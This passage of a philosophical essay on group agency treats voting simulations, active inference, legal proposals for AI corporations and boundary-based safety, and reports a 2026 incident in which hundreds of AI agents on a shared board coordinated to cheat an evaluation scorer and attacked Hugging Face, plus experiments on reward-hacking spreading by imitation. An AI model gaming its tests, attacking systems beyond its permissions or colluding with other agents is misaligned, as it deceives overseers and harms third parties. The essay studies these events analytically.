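The baseline is also weak. Under VCG, each country's pollution depends linearly on the total change in preferences in each country, so a linear regression could predict it just as well without any reference to goals. To show that goals matter, the one-agent model would have to predict the effects of a kind of change that was absent from the regression's data. In the two-country example, if a treaty obliged the second country to stop polluting, the utility function would predict that the first pollutes about 3.33 instead of 3. A regression on past taxes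 could not predict this. The experiment changed only citizens' preferences, so it did not include such a test.

Other assumptions make agency easier to find. Jørgensen and colleagues assume that all the citizens reach a Nash equilibrium, and that changes in preferences do not affect D/B, which they know to be true only under VCG. Each country votes on a single number, so it cannot contradict itself across connected questions as the Court nearly did in *Fulminante*. Strategic voting hardly arises either. VCG's payments remove the reason to lie, and under median voting a citizen who already wants less pollution than the median cannot lower the median by asking for even less. Jørgensen and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept that favors simplicity over realism. Its percentages rank three voting rules in one artificial world and cannot be used to rate the agency of the NFL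 or the KLA.

### Behavior and organization

Pettit denies that outward behavior alone can establish group agency. Jørgensen and colleagues treat the group as a black box and ask only whether the one-agent model predicts the group's behavior, though they do not claim that this captures everything philosophers mean by agency.

The two views are closer than this suggests, because the causal test covers what a group would do if things were different. Like Pettit's robustness requirement, the test rules out the idea that humanity intends to warm the planet.

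It can also expose a puppet, provided that the model includes the puppet's controller. If the person who steers the tidying robot by radio changes goals, the robot's behavior changes too. If the modeler leaves that person out, the robot passes as an agent in its own right. Pettit could fairly say that nobody can choose what to include without looking at how the behavior comes about.

The two sides disagree more sharply about markets. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers, along with an improvising jazz band and a school of fish, as groups to which we might intuitively ascribe collective agency. Under textbook economic assumptions, a market could pass their test. Suppose that buyers value three crates of apples at $10, $8 and $6, and that growing them costs $3, $5 and $7. Trade in a competitive market will stop after two crates, because the third costs $7 to grow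 and the remaining buyer will pay only $6. If the government taxes each crate by $4, only the first is still worth trading. A single agent who wanted to maximize everyone's total gain, after tax, would make the same choices in both cases.

Pettit holds that the traders' separate aims already explain this pattern, so there is no reason to posit another agent. Jørgensen and colleagues could reply that the citizens' separate preferences also explain what a country does under median voting, yet the one-agent model still predicts it well. Pettit cannot simply dismiss this reply, because he used the example of the boiling flask to argue that an explanation in terms of the parts can be true alongside one in terms of the whole.

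His better answer is that nobody could accept an offer on behalf of the apple market, just as nobody could for the bond market. But the same is true of the simulated countries, which have a rule for setting one number and no way to decide anything else. They have at most the first of Pettit's five elements, purposive flexibility, and lack a voice that could make a commitment.

Jørgensen and colleagues could answer that we shouldn't look for a voice in a group of AI systems, because a dangerous group might never announce anything. Pettit can largely agree, since he counts a silent robot as an agent and requires a spokesperson only of groups of people. The disagreement matters more for human groups, where the right test depends on its purpose. An official predicting the effect of a tax on apples can treat the market as an agent if that gives good predictions, but an official seeking an agreement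 needs someone who can make one on the group's behalf.

### Statistical boundaries around a group

Another research program looks for group agents by their boundaries. Active inference is a theory on which living things and other adaptive systems act so that what they sense matches what they expect. It separates an agent from its surroundings by a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between inside and outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning what happens inside gives us no further information about what happens outside. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which several agents share one blanket. Roughly, the rest of the group must affect the world, and be affected by it, only through the parts that face outward.

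A school of fish seems a natural candidate for this approach. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, simulated fish that swim more slowly in darker water and follow their neighbors. No single fish can tell which direction is darker, but the school still finds shade. Heins used the differences in speed between fish to calculate the whole school's estimate of the direction. With 64 fish the estimate closely matched the true direction, scoring 0.97 where 1 would be perfect, but with 256 fish the score fell to 0.54. Heins acknowledges that a direct test would have to show that the school's own motion carries out the proposed calculation. Without such a test, the estimate might exist only in the observer's analysis.

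A group can carry out inference without being an agent. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins and others, 2022) describes a network of simple agents whose combined activity amounts to inference about hidden causes. The network as a whole is passive, because it estimates these causes but does not act on them. This result conflicts with the view, common in active inference, that agents are made of smaller agents at every level.

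In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) simulated a group that acts by choosing repeatedly among three gambling machines. One machine gave the preferred outcome 80 percent of the time, and the other two each gave it 20 percent of the time. One member passed on the results, between 4 and 100 others voted on what to play next, and a final member turned the votes into a choice. The researchers then fitted a model of a single agent to the group's choices and estimated how reliably the group picked the best option.

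When the final member chose each machine with probability equal to its share of the votes, a group of identical members was exactly as reliable as each member. When the final member always chose the machine with the most votes, the group was much more reliable than its members, and the advantage grew with the number of voters. If the members wanted different outcomes, the group's choices looked far more random. As in the pollution experiment, how a group combines its votes affects how much it behaves like one agent.

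The method has trouble distinguishing between causes that produce the same behavior. For example, a group that does not care which outcome it gets will look the same as one that cares but chooses carelessly. Waade and colleagues also set the group's boundary, or Markov blanket, by hand, deciding in advance which members would deal with the outside world. Finding that boundary may be the hardest part for a loose network that people or programs can join and leave.

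## AI agents on a shared message board in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents formed a loose network of this kind. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but they found one another on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest account of how the agents organized themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

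The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit a given software flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and most of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had been given one of these. They wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### Conventions, assignments and promises

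An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted the first message on the main board, which asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They chose names, answered one another by name and developed conventions for shared work. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a proposal. An "owner" was in charge of a particular tool or project.

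About ten hours after the board began, PHASEONE10841 met an agent with the same task and far more computing budget left, and gave it its notes. The successor, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of the name, decided to delegate and "not own everything". It sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

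Even so, PHASEONE[big] sent only about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work into "lanes".

Some assignments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run one of these experiments, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but later tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to "please honor commit", arguing that the scorer would disqualify KAM1196A anyway, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant but concluded, "We'll honor." METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

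### Was the board a group agent?

The agents on the board shared the goal of finding a general way past the scorer. But each also wanted to pass its own task, so the shared goal could have been an overlap of private ones, like the farmers' wish for a clear ditch. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. METR did not check these results closely, but they suggest that most agents had a reason of their own to join.

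The agents also shared a belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had found its answer in an unintended way. This belief shaped most of their work, but it was false because OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours of the board's first message, the agents already knew how to produce answers that would have passed. As the ferry company showed, a false belief does not count against agency. But the board had no way to adopt a belief, which weakens the case for counting it as an agent. When one agent posted a claim, others repeated it, tested it or ignored it.

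The agents' methods for settling conflicts worked well in some small teams. One team had a shared file that only its owner was supposed to change. When the file disappeared and the owner stopped answering, a teammate weighed the rule against the harm of having no file and looked for a precedent. It then announced a countdown to replacing the file, and went ahead when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

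The same conventions failed elsewhere. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another noted that many agents were violating a hold. METR reports no rule about who could issue or overrule a veto, and it is unclear whether the agents had such a rule. The investigators searched the transcripts for team structures but did not have time to read most of the results.

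No agent could speak for the whole board. The board did not verify names, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 had posted keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. A signature can prove which agent wrote a message, but not that the agent had authority to commit anyone else. The KLA's representatives could at least tell diplomats the terms on which it would hold back. METR reports nothing that shows how the board would have answered Hugging Face if the company had asked it to stop.

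The board outlasted many of its members. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, for reasons METR could not determine. All 11 of the agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then. The remaining agents continued at a slower pace, and a new coordinator was active by the next day. Agents that arrived later still found the board and adopted the practice of signing. This is continuity, though weaker than the KLA's after its commander's death, because the attack wound down. Losing the coordinators may not have been the only reason it did, since the attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer.

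Robustness to the members' own aims is the hardest condition to assess. KAM1196A seems to have kept its promise against its private interest, but many of the agents that volunteered for risky experiments had little to lose, because they thought they had already failed or were near the end of their budgets. Agent 49903, which had invented one type of experiment, canceled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it decided the risk to its task was too great. Another agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part.

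About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack were also copies of a single research model. Copies with similar tasks may act alike without any organization, and METR suggests that their similarity helped them understand one another's cryptic messages. Testing whether organization or similarity explains their behavior would require changing the agents' goals and rerunning the events, as researchers did with the simulated countries, but nobody has done this for the board.

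By List and Pettit's standard, the board as a whole was probably a coalition. A few teams within it, such as the one that replaced its missing file, came closer to being agents because they could deal with a surprise by a procedure their members accepted. Even this may overstate their agency, because METR delegated most of its analysis to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

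### Authority without a single decision-maker

In *The Hermon Moment* (2026), the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum thinks something more than a coalition emerged. He distinguishes the message board, which only stored messages, from "the Board", the social order that the agents built by using it. In his view, the Board had authority over its members in a descriptive sense, because they treated what came from it as a reason to act, but this does not make its demands legitimate.

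Agents created conventions by copying one another, and the conventions gained authority because later agents took them as established facts. The agents' mailboxes show how this could happen. On July 9 an agent set up a place for others to leave it messages, and nobody used it. A few hours later another agent, apparently independently, had the same idea because the main list had become too crowded. This time others copied it, and an agent that came across one of the new mailboxes the next day described it as a convention and made its own.

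Grinbaum cites List and Pettit and accepts that the Board did not meet all the criteria of corporate agency. Its membership changed, its boundaries were porous, and it had no unified decision procedure and no way for others to hold it responsible. Changing membership seems the least important, since Debian and the NFL also gain and lose members. The lack of a decision procedure matters most, as it did for the strikers and the rescuers on the beach.

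The Board's authority over individual agents is also limited evidence that the Board itself was an agent. Grinbaum compares it with queues and markets, which also constrain the people who produce them. Someone who arrives at a bus stop treats the queue as a reason to stand at the back, but the queue has not decided anything. The Board had more structure than a queue, including specialized roles and promises that one agent could invoke against another. These features explain why KAM1196A felt bound, but they do not show that anything other than the individual agents was tracking whether the promises were consistent.

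Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which 200 angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon before committing a crime together. Nobody has found such an oath in the July messages, but Grinbaum warns that people will describe the events as though there had been one, treating thousands of small exchanges as the origin of a single agent. News reports had already described a "swarm" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". If people see the Board as a single agent, they will readily blame it, and the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents may escape scrutiny. PHASEONE[big] could similarly be blamed as the leader, although the record does not support the claim that it led.

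The warning is useful because people made several of the important decisions, which matter just as much even if the agents organized themselves afterwards. OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments on July 7, two days after earlier agents' activity set off a security investigation. It then launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days.

### How cheating spreads by imitation

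Imitation may explain much of what happened on the board, with no need to assume a group decision. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behavior spread among the agents "memetically", the way a catchphrase or fashion does. It adds that the strength of this effect is unclear, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

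Experiments can avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent had to write a program and could check it against a set of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

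Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of all earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected. Later, Vaid put agents in networks where each one saw the work of six neighbors.

| Setting | Cheated without exposure to a cheat | Cheated after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a shared record | 4% | 94% |
| New problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
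| New problem, fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 32% | 39% |
| Network of 256 agents | 2% | 44% |

In the first three settings, an agent counted as exposed if it, or the agent whose notes it inherited, had seen a cheat labeled as accepted. In the networks, where submissions had no labels, an agent counted as exposed if at least one of its neighbors cheated.

The team and network figures are weaker evidence of cause than they appear, because some agents in those experiments were more likely than others to see a cheat. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Agents copied it much more often when it was labeled "accepted". Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Rejecting cheats was only a partial remedy. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them, 59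 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows them a method that works.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, all tasks were programming problems, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

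In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Cheating rose or fell as each agent responded to what it saw, rather than because the network adopted a policy. A single agent that wanted to pass the test and had found a method that worked would have used it everywhere at once, rather than leaving most of its parts to fail. In the networks that worked on a different problem, no agent followed the planted cheater. On the first problem, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent, and nothing in the network tried to get around them.

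Contagion differs from group agency because a spreading habit has no goal, whereas a group agent can keep its goal and change its means, as Pettit's tidying robot can. A habit can make a thousand agents behave alike and cause as much damage as a plan would, without giving them any way to decide together what to do next.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside a designed experiment on cheating. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs discovered a flaw in the program that checked them. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found fraudulent proofs instead, so the cheat could spread without any agent proposing it to the others. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems.

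The July incident seems to have involved both contagion and coordination. After one agent posted a working method of attack, hundreds of others switched to it within hours, most for their own reasons, and contagion could explain much of that. It does not explain the handover of PHASEONE10841's notes or the team that waited for a veto before replacing its file, because in those cases agents did different things by arrangement with each other.

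### Corporations for AI agents

It is hard to say how many agents there were in these cases, which is also a problem for the law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults models from other companies and brings in still more. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and the others all deny responsibility.

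Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification of AIs. Thin identification connects an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. This would have been easy in July, because OpenAI was running all the agents. Thick identification divides AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that did the harm. They think the law will need thick identification as well, because people cannot supervise everything their AI agents do.

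They explain the second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one will deter neither, and the law should treat them as a single agent. The number of agents therefore depends on their goals. AIs' goals are hard to observe, and copying adds to the difficulty. One copy's goal may be met if another copy finishes its work, while a different model's goal may be to do the job itself.

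The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It would work in four steps:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp publicly. It can then own property, make contracts and be sued.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a digital certificate. The law recognizes an action as the A-corp's only if it carries this certificate, and the manager can give other AIs limited or temporary permissions.
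3. Whatever the manager's goal is, it needs money and computing power to pursue it. If it gives full control to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend the A-corp's resources, and the manager has no legal remedy. It therefore has a reason to share broad powers only with AIs that share its goals.
4. Managers that choose badly run out of money, and their A-corps fail. Those that survive tend to be the ones that act coherently.

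Suppose the manager is trying to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of it has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The manager could let the copy research or book a taxi to the airport without letting it buy a plane ticket. If the copy proves reliable, the manager can trust it with more. People outside the A-corp don't have to know either AI's goals or how many AIs are involved. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take some of its property, which gives whichever AIs control it a reason to be careful.

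Someone applying a functional criterion first looks for an agent and then asks what legal status it should have. Arbel and colleagues reverse the order and use legal status to create an agent. Unlike a special purpose vehicle, an A-corp would have a manager to decide how to use the A-corp's assets. If the manager makes every decision, it may be the only agent, like Hobbes's king. This hardly matters for deterrence, because a fine would still take resources the manager needs.

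The plan is weakest where it relies on managers to judge the goals of other AIs. Arbel and colleagues accept that managers will get this wrong, and expect the A-corps of those who judge badly to fail. But an A-corp may do serious harm before it fails, and by then it may have nothing left to compensate its victims. Also, A-corps fail when they run out of money, which breaking the law doesn't always cause, so one that profits from undetected crimes could do very well.

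The July agents gave tools and discoveries to strangers and rarely asked for anything in return, and some risked their own tasks to help the others. If AIs in separate A-corps treated one another this way, the register would list them as separate agents when the law needed to treat them as one. Like the twins, they would not mind which of them succeeded, so a fine on one A-corp would do little to stop a project that the others could finish.

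Arbel and colleagues could reply that the July agents had no property to guard, whereas an A-corp would give its managers something to lose. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how AIs would behave once they had property. Arbel and colleagues have built a simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal penalties. But their proposal depends on whether copies of the same model would keep their A-corps' assets apart when they could help one another, which is a different question.

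## A proposed rule for AI to respect the boundaries of agents

The AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and David Dalrymple (known as davidad) have suggested that part of AI safety could be a rule against breaching the boundaries of agents. An AI system that followed the rule would have to identify the boundaries of people, and perhaps of institutions, and avoid crossing them, but it would not have to learn everything people value.

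### From cell membranes to national borders

Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a 2023 survey of this work, lists his six examples: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network, the lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. Critch does not count an arbitrary constraint or social norm as a boundary. He formalizes boundaries using Markov blankets, as active inference does.

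Critch wants to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences. For example, an AI could respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without working out what the bacterium wants. It could respect a person's ability to correct the AI by not tampering with what that person sees, thinks or does.

In December 2022, davidad built the idea into a plan for safe AI called the Open Agency Architecture. The plan relies on his "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", where "deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions. According to the hypothesis, people can find a set of features of possible futures that they understand and that can feasibly all be kept near zero, and doing so would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Boundary violations are davidad's main candidate for these features. An AI that kept them near zero would try to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not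 from cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary.

The proposal needs a definition of a breach, which davidad gave in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. His definition uses a simple model of a person as a separate unit, which outsiders can affect only through normal channels such as the senses. An action breaches the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than one that allows any influence to cross the boundary. By this definition, davidad thought, sealing someone inside their house with concrete is probably a breach, because the model predicts that people can walk down the street. He thought distracting someone by talking probably isn't a breach, and destroying all of a person's food sources almost surely isn't either, so he would add a few positive goals, such as providing food and clean water.

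He called advertising a weak point, because it uses normal channels and can still do harm. One remedy he suggested was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. That would prevent manipulation, but also stop an AI from asking anyone for permission.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a February 2024 exchange, an interviewer suggested that the relevant boundaries were those around humans, to some degree those around plants and animals, and "maybe nations, institutions, and other things". Davidad answered "yes, to first order", but did not say which institutions or how to choose them.

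At the time, the program had one workshop coming up and another planned, and davidad's larger plan had about £50 million in British government funding over three years. The mathematics was incomplete. It assumed a single clock for the whole world, which davidad considered inadequate, and it had no way to represent consent. In his example, an overzealous AI might stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumor because the blade would break the patient's skin. Critch hoped to solve this with "boundary protocols", but davidad did not see how to fill in the details.

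The broader idea remained in use after those workshops. In 2022 davidad had imagined a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees its citizens basic security and does nothing else, and Eric Neyman used the same image in a 2025 essay on superintelligence. Davidad's night watchman would judge the world by how its worst-off citizen fares, counting both boundary violations and shortages of basic resources. Counting institutions as citizens would be risky, because a company facing a hostile takeover could become the worst-off citizen and take priority over every human being.

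### Which institutions would count

Group agency could supply the missing list of institutions. Critch's definition is too broad to do this alone, because it covers a family with a fenced yard, which may not make decisions as a group, and davidad notes that the same concept could help model cells in a flowing liquid. The functional test would keep only collectives that make decisions, which are also the ones that can consent.

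The test also helps to locate a company's boundary, which is better defined by what the company has the authority to decide than by its people and buildings. Employees go home at night, contractors do part of the work, and the files may be stored on another firm's servers. The company's documents and money are inside the boundary because it can decide what happens to them. As with the NFL, the boundary can vary from one matter to another.

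Davidad's definition of a breach fits this picture fairly well. In a simple model of a company, requests might go in and documents come out through people with the authority to handle them. If an AI bribes a clerk for a document, the document leaves by a route that isn't in the model. But if the company's clerks often take bribes, an accurate model would include bribery, and one more bribe would not make its predictions worse. To call the bribe a breach anyway, we have to know who is entitled to release documents. French's rules for recognizing a company's decisions can establish that, but prediction alone can't.

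### Asking four groups for a document

Suppose a resident asks an AI assistant to obtain an unpublished report on pollution in a local river. The report might belong to any of four groups:

- A paint company commissioned it and has the only copy.
- Five factories paid for it together. Each has a copy, and they have no procedure for making joint decisions.
- A loose network of volunteers measured the water and put the results in a shared online folder.
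- Four friends who swim in the river wrote it in a notebook, between entries about their private lives.

| Holder | Who could refuse | Who could consent | What would count as interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Staff with authority over the report, or the board | The same people | Bribing a clerk, guessing a password or posing as an auditor |
| Coalition of factories | Each factory, for its own copy | Each factory, unless it has promised the others secrecy | Breaking into a factory's files, or inducing a factory to break its promise |
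| Network of volunteers | Each volunteer, for their own results | Each volunteer, but nobody for the whole report | Using a leaked link, or taking one volunteer's consent as everyone's |
| Group of friends | Each friend, for what they wrote | Each friend, for what they wrote | Tricking one friend into photographing the others' pages |

One authorized person can consent on the company's behalf even if most of the staff would object, but a sympathetic engineer without that authority cannot. If the press office refuses, the assistant can still write to the board, and the resident may be able to use a public records law or go to court. Unlike using a stolen password, these routes put the refusal before someone entitled to review it.

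The assistant would have to approach the factories one at a time, and the fifth could agree even if the other four refused. If the factories had set up a joint office to handle requests, the assistant should probably start there, as a hat manufacturer would have started with NFL Properties.

The network is the hardest case because nobody can answer a request on behalf of all of it. Each volunteer can still refuse to share their own results, so an AI system shouldn't conclude that the report is free to take. The assistant should collect what individuals agree to share and tell the resident what is missing. It should also ask the people who have the authority to decide. The message-board agent failed to do this when it let another agent veto its plan to request a private dataset, although only the owner could grant or refuse access.

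The friends are not a group agent, yet they may have the strongest claim to be left alone, since the notebook describes their private lives. Breaking in would be wrong in all four cases, but group agency changes whose consent the assistant needs. If the assistant treated the friends like a company, one of them could give away another's secrets. It might also need permission from thousands of employees if it treated the company like a group of friends.

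### Whether group agents deserve protection

*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) distinguishes non-derivative rights, such as human rights, which rest on the importance of whoever holds them, from derivative rights, which rest on their usefulness for something else. For example, doctors have special rights in their work because a system that includes those rights serves society. List holds that groups can have only derivative rights, and only if granting them serves beings that matter in themselves, such as people and perhaps some animals. List and Pettit take the same view in *Group Agency*, arguing that groups should have more limited rights than individuals.

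List applies this to *Citizens United* (2010), in which the U.S. Supreme Court gave companies broad rights to spend money on political speech. He argues that a company's status as a legal person can't justify such rights. Defenders of these rights would have to show that the rights benefit society, which he considers at least contentious.

The paint company's right to keep its report secret is derivative too, since companies might commission fewer honest studies if anyone could take the results. This justification is much weaker if the river supplies drinking water and the report shows that the water is poisonous. But that alone doesn't permit the assistant to break in, because someone still has to decide whether the danger outweighs the company's right, and courts and regulators exist partly to decide this.

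List thinks groups are not conscious, and so denies that they matter in themselves. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2018), he draws on integrated information theory, which connects consciousness with how tightly a system integrates information. A mammal's cortex has massive internal feedback, and List finds nothing comparable in a company. A reply, *What it might be like to be a group agent*, argues that groups could in principle reach the necessary integration, though their experience would probably differ greatly from ours. Even if this is right, it does not show that any existing company is integrated enough to be conscious.

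Silver (2018) poses a more direct challenge in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, arguing that anyone who believes in corporate agency should accept that companies deserve some moral consideration of their own. He considers five accounts of what such consideration requires. The most generous comes from environmental ethics and covers anything with ends of its own, including plants. Companies have ends, such as making a profit. The stricter accounts require feelings, and Silver argues that companies may have states that work like pleasure and pain. For example, a company that wins an award for being a good employer may buy its staff champagne and hang a plaque in the lobby, and one that loses money may lay people off. Silver answers the objection that companies feel nothing by arguing that we attribute feelings to other people because they resemble us, so we are poorly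 placed to judge something so different.

The argument works best against philosophers who define every kind of mental state by its function. List accepts a functional account of agency but not of consciousness, so he can agree that a company reacts to losses much as an animal reacts to injury and still deny that it suffers. Silver expects the practical consequences to be modest, because companies don't fear death, may agree to be broken up for the right price, and mostly need protections for their assets that the law already provides. An AI system that accepted his view might therefore treat the paint company much as before.

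Kendy Hess also defends corporate agency but rejects this conclusion. In *If You Tickle Us* (2013), she argues that companies can be sophisticated moral agents without being the kind of persons who hold significant rights. Silver quotes her as saying that a company can desire resources but cannot feel hunger when it fails to get them. In *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025), Vaidya takes a third position, that companies have moral standing because they are intelligent systems with preferences, whether or not they feel anything. This reasoning would seem to give many AI systems moral standing too.

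*Group Agents and Moral Status* (Lovett and Riedener, 2021) explains why we seem to owe organizations some things but not others. Goldman Sachs has no right to vote, and breaking up Standard Oil was nothing like killing a person. Yet someone who breaks a contract with the University of Oxford seems to wrong the university, and someone who had a happy childhood in an orphanage seems to owe it gratitude. These obligations are hard to reduce to obligations to individual members. Even if all the staff have since left, the former resident has a reason to help when the orphanage runs short of money, and sending flowers to the old staff would not be enough.

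Their solution is that individuals have an interest in taking part in successful collective action. To respect that interest, we have to treat organizations as if they had certain claims on us, though strictly the claims belong to their members. If the resident had signed a confidentiality agreement with the paint company, for example, it would still bind the resident after every manager had changed. This supports List's view that individuals are what matter, and gives a reason besides efficiency to respect a group's decisions. It also suggests that some groups have weaker claims than others. Lovett and Riedener conclude that their view undermines the political obligations of people under autocracies but not those of citizens in democracies. A shell company in which nobody takes part would presumably have little claim either.

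### Families and communities that decide nothing together

A family can deserve protection even if it never makes a decision as a group. An AI system that secretly read a family's messages would wrong each person who wrote them, even if the family had no spokesperson. The wrong is mostly a violation of individual privacy.

A community is harder to protect this way because an AI can destroy one without crossing anyone's boundary. Suppose an AI working for a property developer buys the houses in a fishing village one by one at generous prices. Every seller agrees, and the village has no council to object. After ten years the few remaining residents have lost their neighbors, their school and their summer festival.

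A commenter on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes a more extreme version, in which an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it and then stops maintaining the machines. People die, although the AI has arguably respected everyone's boundaries. The compiler replies that an AI that had promised to support people would be stealing from them by breaking its promise. This may be right, but it makes the rule depend on what the AI has promised, so it doesn't help the villagers, who were promised nothing.

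Davidad's approach would add preserving communities to the list of goals that includes clean water. Someone would then have to say which communities count and what would preserve them, which is much harder than specifying clean water. Lovett and Riedener set aside social groups such as nationalities, but their argument could extend to the village. If people have an interest in successful collective action, so do those who run the festival, even though they only act jointly. The developer's AI should then count their loss as a harm, without giving the village a veto over each sale.

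Protecting a community as a unit can also harm its members. Critch's examples include social groups that stay apart from each other. Suppose a strict religious community forbids contact with outsiders, and a 17-year-old member asks an AI how to apply to college. If the AI protected the community's separation, it would have to refuse. On List's view, the community has no claim of its own to weigh against hers, although her parents and neighbors may have interests that count.

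### List's comparison of groups with AI systems

An AI assistant that goes looking for a document may itself be an agent, which raises the question of who is responsible for what it does. Suppose the assistant guesses the paint company's password even though the resident, the developer and the regulator all took reasonable care. A person who did this would be responsible. If the assistant can't be held responsible and no human is fully to blame, there is a responsibility gap. List sees this problem with both companies and AI systems.

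List accepts that people share responsibility for what a company or an AI system does if they carried out the action, authorized it or designed the system. But he doubts that their shares will always add up to enough responsibility for what was done. He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on the responsibility. Assets or insurance would back that responsibility. Where responsible AI is unrealistic, owners or operators could face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were not at fault.

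A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both options. Requiring AI to be a moral agent could keep useful medical tools off the market, even though regulators can test them without settling whether they are moral agents. Strict liability would burden people who, by assumption, are not fully responsible. Comparing AI to a company does not help decide who should pay. Members make up a company and a board controls it, but there may be no one with comparable control over an AI system that keeps changing after it is sold. If the developer pays because it agreed to, that is ordinary corporate liability and needs no new theory of AI. For medical AI, the reply suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

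The fairness objection is strong when nobody could have prevented the harm. Strict liability is easier to defend if a company accepts it in advance as a condition of its license, and List could welcome making a group agent responsible. Insurance compensates victims, but unless premiums rise with risk, it gives developers little reason to make their systems safer. The reply also describes AI that can reason at all as "largely conceptual", which is out of date. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but one stayed out because it judged the attack malicious, which showed some ability to make moral judgments.

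List applies the same standard to the rights of AI systems as to those of companies. The law could let an AI own property or make contracts if this served people's interests, as supporters of algorithmic corporations think it would. But he considers a conscious company very unlikely, whereas a computer built more like a brain might one day become conscious and then have a claim to protection for its own sake.

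### Starting from boundaries the law already protects

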